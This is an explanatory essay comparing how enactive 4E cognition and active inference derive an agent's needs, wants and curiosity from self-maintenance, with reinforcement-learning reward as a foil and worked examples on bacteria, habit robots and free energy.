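# How wants, needs and curiosity arise in agents: the accounts of active inference and 4E cognition

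## What are the two programmes, and what do they set out to explain?

4E cognition and active inference are two research programmes in the study of mind. 4E cognition is a family of views from philosophy and cognitive science. According to these views, thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Researchers in both programmes explain in a similar way where agents (animals, people or machines that act) get their goals. Roughly, they hold that an agent has goals because it has to keep itself in existence.

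Comparing living things with machines that learn makes the question clearer. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called reward. A designer writes the rule that produces this number, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. Nobody wrote such a rule for bacteria or infants, yet some outcomes seem to matter to them. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poisons, and it may die if it gets this wrong. An infant cries when it is hungry, and also spends hours handling things that do nothing to feed it.

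Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to some kind of intrinsic preferences. Neither programme denies this history, but enactive writers in particular add that something about the individual living bacterium, as it is now, makes sugar good for it, however it came to be that way. A rival answer is that perhaps the bacterium's rule came from natural selection, much as a program's comes from its designer, and there is no more to explain.

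### Needs, wants and curiosity

A need is a condition that must hold, or an internal quantity that must stay in range, for the agent to persist. A want is a state of affairs that the agent acts to bring about. Curiosity is acting to gain information, even when the information brings no immediate benefit.

A bumblebee burns sugar quickly in flight, and if it runs out it can no longer fly or keep warm, so it needs sugar whether or not it is doing anything to get it. When it heads for a patch of blue flowers where it fed yesterday, it wants to be at those flowers. A bee can also want something that no longer meets any need. If an experimenter trains it to visit blue discs and then stops filling them, it will keep coming for a while. And it can need something without wanting it, such as nectar free of certain pesticides, which it cannot taste and does nothing to avoid. A bee shows curiosity on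 its first trip out, when it turns round before feeding and hovers in widening arcs, facing the nest, and so learns what the entrance looks like. There is no food there, and what it learns is useful only on the way home.

Belikov also cites bumblebees that roll small balls without any external reward. This looks like motivation from within, but it is a less certain example of curiosity, since a bee might learn nothing from rolling a ball.

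Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between needing and wanting. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, uses responses to cues that predict a reward as a proxy for wanting, and hungry people's responses to the sight of food as a proxy for needing. Activity in the ventral tegmental area and the ventral striatum, which belong to the brain's dopamine system, was more consistent for wanting. Activity in the middle and rear insula, a region of cortex that receives signals from the inner organs, was more consistent for needing. Some areas responded in both conditions. The proxies are rough, and part of the difference may come from comparing food with other kinds of cue, but the result fits the idea that wanting and needing involve two processes.

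They still interact. A cue that an animal has learned to connect with reward attracts the animal, and Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe how this attraction changes with the state of the body, without the animal having to learn anything new about the cue. So an animal cannot simply be looking up a stored value for each thing it meets. Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu (2024), in *Needing*, use active inference to model the link. They define need states as internal states that arise from deprivation of crucial biological stimuli, unlike needs as defined above, which an animal has even when it has just eaten. In their model, a need state raises the precision (roughly, the confidence) that the agent attaches to whatever leads to its preferred states, and they conclude that this amplifies wanting for the relevant things.

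### The four Es

The Es stand for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. On the embodied view, the rest of the body, including its posture, movements and organs, helps to shape thought or forms part of it. On the embedded view, thinkers rely on their surroundings, as people do when they work out a long sum on paper. On the extended view, some tools are even parts of the mind. The best-known example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who uses his notebook to find a museum's address, much as other people use their memory. On the enactive view, a creature perceives and understands by acting, and its own activity determines what its surroundings mean to it.

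The 4E label grew out of academic meetings in 2006 and 2007, but Randall Beer's personal history of the field, *¡Vivan las Revoluciones!*, traces the ideas back 75 years and says they reached their modern form between 1985 and 1995. The four approaches are united mostly by their opposition to the view that thinking is computation over internal symbols inside a single head. Richard Menary warned in his *Introduction to the special issue on 4E cognition* that grouping them together can hide incompatibilities. Even their shared opposition is doubtful, since according to Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), some versions of embodied cognition stay close to the standard computational picture and reduce the "body" to a set of representations in the brain.

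Most of this has little bearing on the question of goals. Otto's notebook, for example, explains how he finds the museum but not why he wants to go. The claim about goals comes mostly from one branch of the enactive strand, which Gallagher calls autopoietic enactivism. (Sensorimotor enactivists, another branch, study how seeing depends on a grasp of how the view changes as one moves, which could be true of a creature to which nothing mattered.) The autopoietic branch is named after a theory that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s, which holds that a living thing continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. Later enactivists added adaptivity, the ability to register a drift towards breakdown and act in time to prevent it.

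In this account, goals arise because a cell has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart. Its interactions with the world can therefore go well or badly for it, by a standard that nobody had to supply. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) adopt this explanation of norms in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, which is of interest because Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning.

### The free energy principle and active inference

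Active inference arrives at a similar view through statistics. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to anything that persists. Living things occupy a small part of the range of states they could be in. Fish stay in water, and a human body stays close to 37 degrees. Which states are probable depends on the kind of creature, and a creature that strays far into improbable states tends not to survive. The principle holds that any system that persists can be described as keeping its sensory states unsurprising under a model of its world. Surprise here means improbability, not the feeling of astonishment. Free energy is used in place of surprise because it is easier to compute.

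Active inference is the theory of behaviour that Friston and his colleagues built on this principle. When an agent's predictions and sensations disagree, it can revise the predictions, which is perception, or change the world to match them, which is action. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) illustrates action with the example of raising a finger. The brain predicts the sensations of a raised finger while the finger is still down, and the mismatch drives the movement that resolves it. Wants work in the same way. A warm-blooded animal in the cold "expects", in this technical sense, to be warm, and moves to make that expectation true. Curiosity arises because an agent that is unsure about its world can often reduce free energy in the long run by exploring it.

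Describing wanting as a kind of prediction is odd. People can expect rain and want sunshine, and the want does not seem to be a second prediction held more firmly. Critics have objected that active inference treats organisms as holders of beliefs and so fails to explain agents that desire things. *Born to Act*, a defence of the theory, takes up this objection. Many enactivists have a different complaint. They reject the idea that a creature deals with the world through an internal model of it, and such a model is central to active inference.

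### Reward and intrinsic reward

The engineering alternative needs a little more detail, because much of the later argument turns on it. A reinforcement learner, or agent, interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action, and then receives a new state and a reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. Learning consists in changing the policy so as to increase the expected sum of future rewards, in which later ones usually count for less:

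R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. An agent with γ near 0 maximises only the next reward, while an agent with γ near 1 will accept small losses now for larger gains later.

A standard classroom example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office and runs on a battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. It earns +1 for each can, and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. With suitable odds, the trained robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. This behaviour depends on a penalty the designer chose, though an onlooker could easily think the robot was looking after itself. If the designer had chosen +3 instead of −3, the same algorithm would have produced a robot that never goes to its charger. In the vocabulary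 above, the robot needs charge, but its wants track that need only as far as its designer made them.

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this hypothesis a dogma, though a fruitful one, and draw on earlier proofs of when it holds. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can express a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, which rules out an agent that cannot compare a walk on the beach with a good breakfast. Abel and colleagues also cite a result that such rewards cannot capture goals with several separate criteria. This may matter for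 creatures with several needs, since no amount of food makes up for a lack of air, although a simple reward for each further moment of survival would handle that case.

Since the 1990s, researchers have experimented with intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience or internal state rather than from success at a set task. Psychologists use the term differently. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) places intrinsic reward in the agent's learning algorithm, where it serves either as a bonus on top of the ordinary reward or as the only reward. Belikov discusses one example in detail, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. In a grid world with four possible moves, a cell that is open on all sides offers four different outcomes, or 2 bits. In a dead end, three of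 the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are only two outcomes, or 1 bit. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore leave dead ends for open ground without being told to.

However, somebody chose the formula. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents intrinsic motivation as an attempt to explain where rewards come from, and proposes splitting the environment into two parts, one of which is inside the agent and computes the reward. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, uses the same split. This moves the calculation into the agent but doesn't explain why the agent has that calculation rather than another.

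Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses arise from the agent. A thermostat-like controller registers at each moment how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner does better, since it can judge an action by everything that followed. In both cases the standard comes from outside the agent. Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic motivation and active inference reduce this dependence, but that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

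### One thesis, three readings

Both programmes hold that a thing that has to keep itself going has needs for that reason, and that its wants and curiosity grow out of those needs. This claim can be read in three ways, which are easy to confuse and require quite different evidence.

Anything that maintains itself under threat of breakdown might, for that reason alone, have goals of its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) leans towards this view. Following the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson, it argues that an observer specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas an organism's most primitive goal, to become and remain a viable unity, comes from its own organisation. A candle flame is a problem for this view. It melts its own wax and draws in its own air, and it goes out if it stops, yet hardly anyone thinks that a flame wants wax. Enactivists can reasonably reply that a flame does not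 build its own boundary or act to prevent its own extinction, but with each condition they add, self-maintenance itself explains less of why something has goals.

Self-maintenance might instead be necessary for goals, so that only a thing that maintains itself can have them. Rafiee and Sutton describe autonomy in a similar way: on the enactive view, a system is autonomous only if it has a body that sustains and regulates itself. A chess program is the obvious counterexample. It wants checkmate by the definition given earlier, because it acts to bring checkmate about, but it has no self to maintain. Defenders answer that the goal really belongs to the programmers. It is hard to tell whether that is a fact about chess programs or a decision about how to use the word "goal". Settling the question would require finding some difference in behaviour between agents that maintain themselves and agents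 that do not, and knowing what counts as self-maintenance in a machine. Rafiee and Sutton list battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates, but do not choose among them.

An engineer can ignore both disputes and treat self-maintenance as a useful design. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* takes living things as a model for machines that learn and direct themselves. In the same spirit, Belikov proposes an experiment that puts agents with intrinsic rewards in a world where energy is scarce, so that they cannot sustain the repetitive habits in which they tend to get stuck, to see whether they go on to learn more. The experiment would not settle whether flames or chess programs have goals. Nor would failure refute the claims about organisms, since a cell's goals may come from its metabolism even if having to manage a battery does not help a robot learn.

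## How does the enactive account get needs from a body that keeps itself going?

The idea that a cell's goals come from its metabolism is older than the enactive account. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, was working on it in the early 1950s. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the matter it has, an organism takes in food, builds some of it into its body and sheds old material. It stays the same organism while its atoms are replaced, and it dies if this exchange stops. Jonas saw both freedom and necessity in this, because an organism does not depend on any particular atoms but always needs new ones and must act to get them.

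Enactivists call a system precarious if its processes would stop once it ceased to maintain them. A candle flame is also precarious and keeps its shape while its matter changes, so a theory of life needs a further criterion. Maturana and Varela, working in Chile independently of Jonas, proposed self-production, or autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces both the enzymes that keep it running and the membrane that surrounds it. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components both regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit.

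### From self-production to purpose

Autopoietic theory at first had no place for purposes. *Living systems*, a critique of the enactive account, points out that the theory treats life like any other natural phenomenon, which occurs without goals or intentions. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) reject the view, common since Immanuel Kant, that biologists may describe organisms *as if* they had purposes but can never find purposes in nature. They think Jonas's ideas and autopoiesis together justify saying that organisms do have purposes.

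Weber and Varela argue that a cell makes itself a distinct individual by producing itself. Because its existence is precarious, events around it can help it continue or help destroy it. Things therefore become attractive or repellent to the cell, a value they do not have in physics. Sucrose, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria seek it out and use it to stay alive. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, meaning the physical impacts it receives, from its world, meaning those impacts as they affect its survival. Later enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the activity that turns an environment into a world.

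Thompson (2007) builds on this in *Mind in life* to argue that life and mind are continuous, so even a bacterium has a minimal form of mind. Weber and Varela similarly attribute a subjective perspective to the simplest organisms. But an organism can have needs without having a mind or a perspective. One can accept that a bacterium needs sugar, and that sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism like the bacterium's, and still doubt that the bacterium has a point of view.

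### Why alive or dead is not enough

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Sussex, found a gap in the argument. A system is either autopoietic or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose a cell falls apart when its energy store drops below 2 units. By this definition, it is just as alive at 3 units as at 9. A biologist watching the store run down from 9 to 3 can see that things are getting worse, but the definition doesn't require the cell to register the difference. The cell might survive many such drops because it is sturdy, without ever responding to one. Autopoiesis alone therefore allows for the cell's death, but not for hunger, illness or improvement.

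Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, fills the gap by adding adaptivity. Let x be the cell's energy store and b the level at which the cell breaks down. Autopoiesis depends only on whether x is above b. An adaptive cell also responds to whether x is rising or falling near b. If x is falling, a mechanism in the cell slows or reverses the fall before x reaches b, and if x is rising, the mechanism stays off. The cell only has to work differently in the two cases and does not need to calculate anything or represent b.

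A merely autopoietic cell therefore has needs but no wants, because it does nothing in particular to meet them. Wants come in with adaptivity.

This change is larger than it may look. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) warn that the label "autopoietic enactivism" can mislead, because the main ideas of the approach extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. Barrett thinks that adaptivity clarifies how self-production leads to sense-making but leaves the nature of value ambiguous. Barrett also asks whether a purely proscriptive norm, one that only rules things out, can be enough. Adaptivity as described here keeps a cell away from the limits of what it can survive, but it gives a cell far from those limits no reason to prefer one thing to another.

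### What makes something an agent

A living thing undergoes many changes that it does not bring about. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent.

The first requirement is individuality, which means that the system must set its own boundary rather than merely have one that an observer finds convenient. A gas in a container fails because the container holds it together. On this view, most robots also fail, because a robot is one thing only because its parts are bolted together and its designer finds the whole useful.

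The second condition is what they call interactional asymmetry: the agent must be the source of what it does. It is tempting to spell this out in terms of energy, but a gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, and it is still the bird that flies to the tree. Correlations between the system's states and later events do no better. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues put the asymmetry into a third equation:

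dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some period T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. In the third, the agent changes some of those conditions at certain times. For example, a diver standing on the edge makes a few muscle movements that replace the conditions of standing on rock with those of falling. The diver brings about this change, even though gravity then causes most of the motion.

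The third condition is normativity. The agent's activity must be guided by a norm of its own that it can fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, so their motion does not meet this condition. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from an individual and are produced by that person's own muscles, but they serve no norm of the person's, so they are not actions. Conversely, when a mother warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where it should, but the mother does the regulating. A bacterium meets all three conditions when it swims up a food gradient and adjusts its swimming to the state of its metabolism.

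In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network, supports another, and would run down in isolation. The network depends on conditions in its environment, and it changes its relation to the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. They deliberately leave metabolism and life out of the definition. They add in a footnote that the regulation has to come from the system as a whole. A component that enforces a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system as an outside constraint. That would rule out the can-collecting robot, whose penalty for a flat battery was set by its designer.

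The short definition needs Di Paolo's stricter idea of adaptivity to exclude a candle flame. The flame's melting, burning and updraught depend on one another, and the updraught helps to maintain the burning, so the flame seems to qualify as a network of the right kind. But it is not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, because it does not change how it draws in air depending on whether it is about to go out.

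### A bacterium with no sense organs

Weber and Varela's example of the bacterium and sucrose suggests that a bacterium seeks sugar because sugar feeds it. Biologists long thought this was false of *E. coli*. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that it is attracted to some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores some it metabolises well. Receptors on its surface seemed to steer it regardless of its metabolism. Later researchers found nearly the opposite in another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*. It is not attracted to chemicals that resemble food but cannot be metabolised, and if experimenters block its metabolism of one food, it stops being attracted to that food but not to others.

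Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated an extreme version of the second kind of bacterium (chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals). It has no receptors at all. Its metabolism comes down to one reaction:

material + energy source → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that produces it, but it also decays, so without supplies it disappears. The bacterium's chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is, while a starving one makes long runs and moves away.

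Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square 200 units wide. When they put food in one place, the bacteria gathered there. When they also spread a second food everywhere, at half the peak concentration of the first, the bacteria mostly stopped gathering because they were already fed. With two foods in two corners, a chemical that blocked the metabolism of one food drove the bacteria away from that corner but left those at the other in place. In a field of uniform food, the same kind of inhibitor repelled the bacteria, though they could detect it only through its effect on their metabolism. In another run, food on the right of the square attracted a bacterium only after it had wandered through a strip on the left and picked up a missing ingredient. In a landscape with two resource gradients and a patch of toxin, the bacteria settled where the combination let their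 metabolism run, rather than where either resource was most concentrated.

The last two results fit the enactive claim especially well, because what attracts the bacterium depends on what it can use at that moment, given its history. But the model starts with a membrane rather than producing one, so it is not autopoietic by Maturana and Varela's definition. The researchers also set the rate constants by hand to produce the phenomena they wanted to show.

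The modellers also chose the link between catalyst and tumbling. If they had reversed it, so that a fed bacterium ran and a starving one tumbled, the metabolism and its needs would have been the same, but the bacteria would have left the food and stayed in barren places. The metabolism determines what the bacterium needs, but whether the bacterium wants what it needs depends on the link, which in real bacteria was set by natural selection. The same problem arose with the robot whose designer might have rewarded a flat battery, and enactivists need an answer to it. Their best answer is probably that a bacterium with the reversed link would not last, which is true but is an explanation by selection.

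A creature that senses only its own metabolism is also limited in what it can do. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) used a similar model to compare bacteria that respond only to their metabolism with bacteria that respond only to their surroundings. In some situations, neither kind could act to prolong its survival. A mechanism that switched between the two responses was enough to combine them, and there is evidence that *E. coli* responds in both ways.

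### Wants that have nothing to do with survival

People want to finish crosswords and to sit in their usual chair. If all norms came from metabolism, the enactive account would have to trace these wants back to food and warmth, which nobody has done convincingly. Extending the account from cells to animals is also a problem. Weber and Varela concede that a many-celled body is not an autopoietic unit in the way a cell is, and hold that it gets its autonomy through its nervous system.

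The enactive solution is to look for other things that sustain themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes in an agent's network to be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, so a threat to one of these need not threaten the agent's life.

An early model shows how such a pattern might preserve itself. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) describes simulated robots that steer towards lights. Each artificial neuron had a range of activity, and when it left that range its connections began to change. Di Paolo evolved the robots, by repeated selection, both to reach a series of lights and to keep their neurons within range. He then swapped left and right in their vision. At first the robots could no longer approach the lights. The inversion had also pushed their neurons out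 of range, so their connections kept changing until the activity settled, and by then the robots were approaching lights again. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a later study that built on the model, explains that it is a minimal version of an experiment in which a man wore distorting spectacles until he got used to them.

The robots had no training in coping with inverted vision and received no signal that they were failing to reach the light. Still, a robot could have stabilised its neurons in other ways, such as by sitting still in the dark. Stable neurons and approaching lights went together because Di Paolo had selected for both. The model shows that a system can recover a behaviour by restoring an internal balance, but not that keeping the balance would have produced that behaviour in the first place.

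More recent work centres on habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) treats a habit as the behavioural counterpart of the autopoietic cell, a precarious structure that lasts only by maintaining itself. Each exercise of a habit makes the next more likely, and a habit that nobody exercises fades. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* applies this idea to wants. When two ways of doing something work equally well, the agent prefers the one it is used to. On this view, someone who always walks to work along the canal wants to take that route partly because taking it keeps the habit going.

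Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a controller for a simulated robot on this principle. They compare it to a path worn across a lawn. The more people use the path, the less grass grows on it, and the more likely the next person is to follow it. The robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in an abstract space, and the controller lays down nodes in this space as the robot moves. Each node records a point, the direction and speed at which the robot's state was changing there, and a weight. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes push its motors to do what they did before, and the patterns it has repeated most often and most recently push hardest. The controller contains no reward and no list of possible actions. They tested it in worlds of one and two dimensions. They could imprint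 a pattern of behaviour on the robot, but patterns also formed spontaneously. Under certain conditions, patterns kept themselves going through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings together.

So behaviour can organise itself without reward, but it is less clear that the robot wants anything. Egbert and Barandiaran built in the rule that repetition strengthens a pattern, and given that rule some patterns were bound to outlast others. Some paths across a lawn also outlast others because people keep using them, but the paths don't want anything. Smoking is a habit that maintains itself, and smokers do want cigarettes, but the habit damages the body it depends on. If a habit and a metabolism each set norms, the smoker's two norms conflict, and the account does not determine which one counts as the smoker's own.

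### What about curiosity?

Enactivists have said much less about curiosity than about needs, and the agents in their models show little sign of it. The simulated bacteria explore only when they are starving, and they stop as soon as they find any food that will do, even if there is something else nearby. The habit robot tends to repeat whatever it has already done. Weber and Varela's claim that a living thing always has to deal with its surroundings does not explain curiosity either, because an animal can deal with its surroundings without being interested in them.

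The enactive work that comes closest to a theory of curiosity is about play. *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher, 2007) discusses how players create norms that have no basis in metabolism. A child who feeds a doll with an empty spoon can do it wrong by the rules of the game, and can also change those rules. This explains how an activity can come to matter without serving any need, but not why an animal should seek information in particular, or why it examines a new object and then loses interest.

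### Bodies, surroundings and tools

Enactivists who follow Di Paolo hold that a body is essential to having a mind, a view that *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* calls "deep embodiment". This is a stronger claim than what many researchers mean by embodiment, which is that a body makes certain tasks easier. It rests on the argument from precariousness, that without a body that can fall apart there would be no needs. The body also limits which further wants can arise. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), robots that could see and robots that could hear formed habits under the same kind of controller, and the habits were more alike within each group than between the groups.

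Embeddedness matters because a need is a relation between a body and its environment. In Egbert's simulated world, a bacterium could use the food on the right only after picking up a missing ingredient, though the food itself had not changed.

If an agent's boundary can extend to include tools, it is unclear whose needs count. *Defining Agency* offers some guidance by counting a process as part of the agent only if it depends on the rest of the network and would run down without it. Otto's notebook fails this test because paper lasts without Otto. A dialysis machine also fails, because it runs on mains electricity and does not depend on the patient. The patient depends on the machine, and so needs electricity in the same way as water, but the machine itself has no needs. A beaver's dam protects the beaver and decays unless the beaver repairs it, so on a literal reading of the definition,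 the dam's upkeep is part of the agent and a leak is similar to a bodily injury.

Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), argues that the enactive concept of agency, unlike the usual philosophical concept based on intentions, can show that some groups and some combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents. If so, such a system has needs of its own, which its members may not share. For example, a firm may need its clerks to work late when the clerks themselves have no such need, and the theory gives no reason to put either party first.

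### Is what keeps an agent going good for it?

If a bacterium needs sugar to persist, it will not persist without sugar. But sugar is *good* for the bacterium only if persisting is good for it, and the enactive argument assumes that norm when it was supposed to derive it. A hurricane needs warm water and dies away over land, but nobody thinks that reaching the coast is bad for it. *Living systems* makes an objection of this kind, concluding that the dynamics of organisms and their surroundings do not justify the talk of purposes that enactivists base on them.

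Enactivists can reply that a hurricane does nothing to avoid the coast. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that because an organism is precarious, there is always something it ought to do for itself if it is to go on existing, so no observer has to supply the standard. This answers the charge that the norm is arbitrary, because the activity of bacteria is itself organised around staying alive, whereas a standard based on their colour would have to be imposed by an observer. But the "ought" depends on the condition "if it is to go on existing". In the same way, a burglar ought to wear gloves if he is to avoid leaving fingerprints, but it does not follow that he ought to wear gloves.

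Jonas had a different reply, which Weber and Varela adopt. People know from their own case that staying alive matters to them. Since people are organisms, things matter to at least one kind of organism, and people can recognise the same striving in others. In Jonas's words, "life can only be known by life". This supplies the missing premise, at least for human beings, but the argument is weaker for bacteria. Things may matter to humans because of their nervous systems and feelings rather than their metabolisms. The step from one's own hunger to a bacterium's is an analogy, and critics have called it anthropomorphism.

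Without Jonas's appeal to experience, the argument yields needs and a standard by which an organism's behaviour succeeds or fails. That may be all a science of behaviour requires, but it does not establish that success matters to the organism. Barrett asks whether the enactive turn to norms brings real purpose back into biology or only explains better why organisms seem to have purposes. Given these arguments, the second answer is easier to defend.

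### Suicide, sacrifice and reproduction

If an agent's norms come from keeping itself in existence, it is puzzling that some agents act against their own existence, as when a hunger striker chooses to die for a cause. Enactivists usually answer that people have several identities, and that a person may give up the biological one to preserve another, such as being someone who does not betray her friends. *Defining Agency* leaves room for this, since it only requires an action to help maintain *some* of the processes that make up the agent. This answer is quite plausible for the hunger striker but much less so for most suicides, where people want unbearable pain to stop and are not obviously preserving anything. The answer may also fit every case, because almost any want belongs to some pattern that would fade if nobody acted on it. If enactivists can always find such a pattern, their theory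 predicts very little.

Sacrifice in other animals poses a different problem for the enactive account. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen. One could treat the colony as the agent, since it maintains itself, but then the individual bee seems to have no norms of her own, even though she also has a metabolism and avoids danger at other times. Natural selection explains the behaviour more simply. Workers rarely breed, and a worker that dies defending the nest protects relatives that carry copies of her genes.

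Reproduction is the most serious of these cases because it is so common. Autopoietic theory reasonably leaves it out of the definition of life, since a mule is alive but cannot breed. But Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, using their last strength on behaviour that is disastrous by the standard of their own persistence. Even a bacterium uses its resources to divide, and so stops being one individual. Weber and Varela deny that survival for its own sake is the standard. They quote Jonas's remark that if lasting were all that counted, life would never have begun, and that one should ask "duration of what?" For the salmon, the obvious candidate is its lineage. But a lineage has no membrane or metabolism and does not act, so it cannot supply norms in the way a cell is supposed to.

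## How does active inference turn staying alive into wanting?

Active inference also begins with the fact that organisms persist, but describes it in terms of probability rather than metabolism. An organism survives by staying in the few states that are probable for its kind. An observer could measure these probabilities for any organism that survives, but to act on them, the organism itself must contain something that works as a record of them. Friston calls this its model.

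The word "model" covers more than beliefs in a brain. In a published 2012 conversation with Thornton and Clark, Friston counts the eye's receptors as part of the model, because receptors that respond only to certain wavelengths embody an assumption about the light that will reach them.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives a physics-based version of the argument. Random disturbances push any system about, so if a system stays in the same region for a long time, its own dynamics must tend to push it back from improbable states towards probable ones. De Vries adds that the dynamics allow us to interpret the system's inner states as beliefs but do not require us to.

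### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of an observation o, under a model m, is

surprise = −ln p(o | m)

where p(o | m) is the probability that the model gives to the observation and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

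An agent can seldom calculate this directly, because p(o | m) is a sum over everything that might have caused the observation. De Vries imagines a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values. The sum would have 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Variational free energy avoids the sum by using the agent's current guess about the causes. If s is the hidden cause and q(s) is the probability that the agent now gives it, then (leaving out m, which stays the same throughout)

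F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Since p(o, s) equals p(s | o) × p(o), the same quantity splits into two parts:

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The first part is the surprise. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the agent's guess is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so free energy can never be lower than surprise. If an agent gets its free energy down to 1 nat, its surprise is at most 1 nat.

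Suppose an animal feels a pang and has to guess whether its stomach is empty. Its model gives an empty stomach a probability of 0.2, and gives a pang a probability of 0.9 if the stomach is empty and 0.1 if it is not. A pang then has an overall probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35 nats. If the animal thinks its stomach is equally likely to be empty or not, its free energy is 1.43 nats. Perception reduces this to 1.35 nats, the level of the surprise, by using Bayes' rule to revise the probability of an empty stomach to 0.69. Changing the belief further can't reduce free energy while the animal still feels the pang, but action can lower the surprise itself. If the animal eats and the pang stops, the new sensation has a surprise of only 0.30 nats.

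### Wanting as a kind of prediction

The animal's model makes hunger pangs improbable, so eating reduces its surprise. Modellers generalise this by giving an agent prior preferences, a probability distribution in which the outcomes it wants have high probabilities. The distribution can be over observations, such as feeling fed, or over states of the world, such as being at the nest. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the distribution as a model of the states a self-regulating system must stay within to persist. He also says that in simulations it works much like a reward function, which raises the question of whether the preferences come from the agent's survival or from the programmer.

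In the 2012 conversation, the philosopher Andy Clark describes the desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now. Drinking removes the prediction error. But Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that a thirsty agent could also remove the error by ceasing to predict that it will drink. That would usually be easier than finding water.

The standard answer is that a prediction behaves like a want, rather than an ordinary belief, when it has high precision, which is the confidence attached to a prediction or a sensation. Suppose a cold animal's sensors read 35 degrees and its built-in prediction is 37. In the simplest models, the animal's estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the sensors, the estimate is 36.8. The sensor reading is then 1.8 degrees below the estimate, and the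 animal can remove that error by shivering. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 35.2, only 0.2 degrees above the reading, so there is little error for shivering to remove.

*Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, calls such predictions optimistic. In their example, an animal keeps predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and so keeps looking for food. They suggest that some predictions about the body are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or through learning from parents and peers. A want can also turn back into a belief. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and finds out she is not may revise the prediction and stop trying to live up to it.

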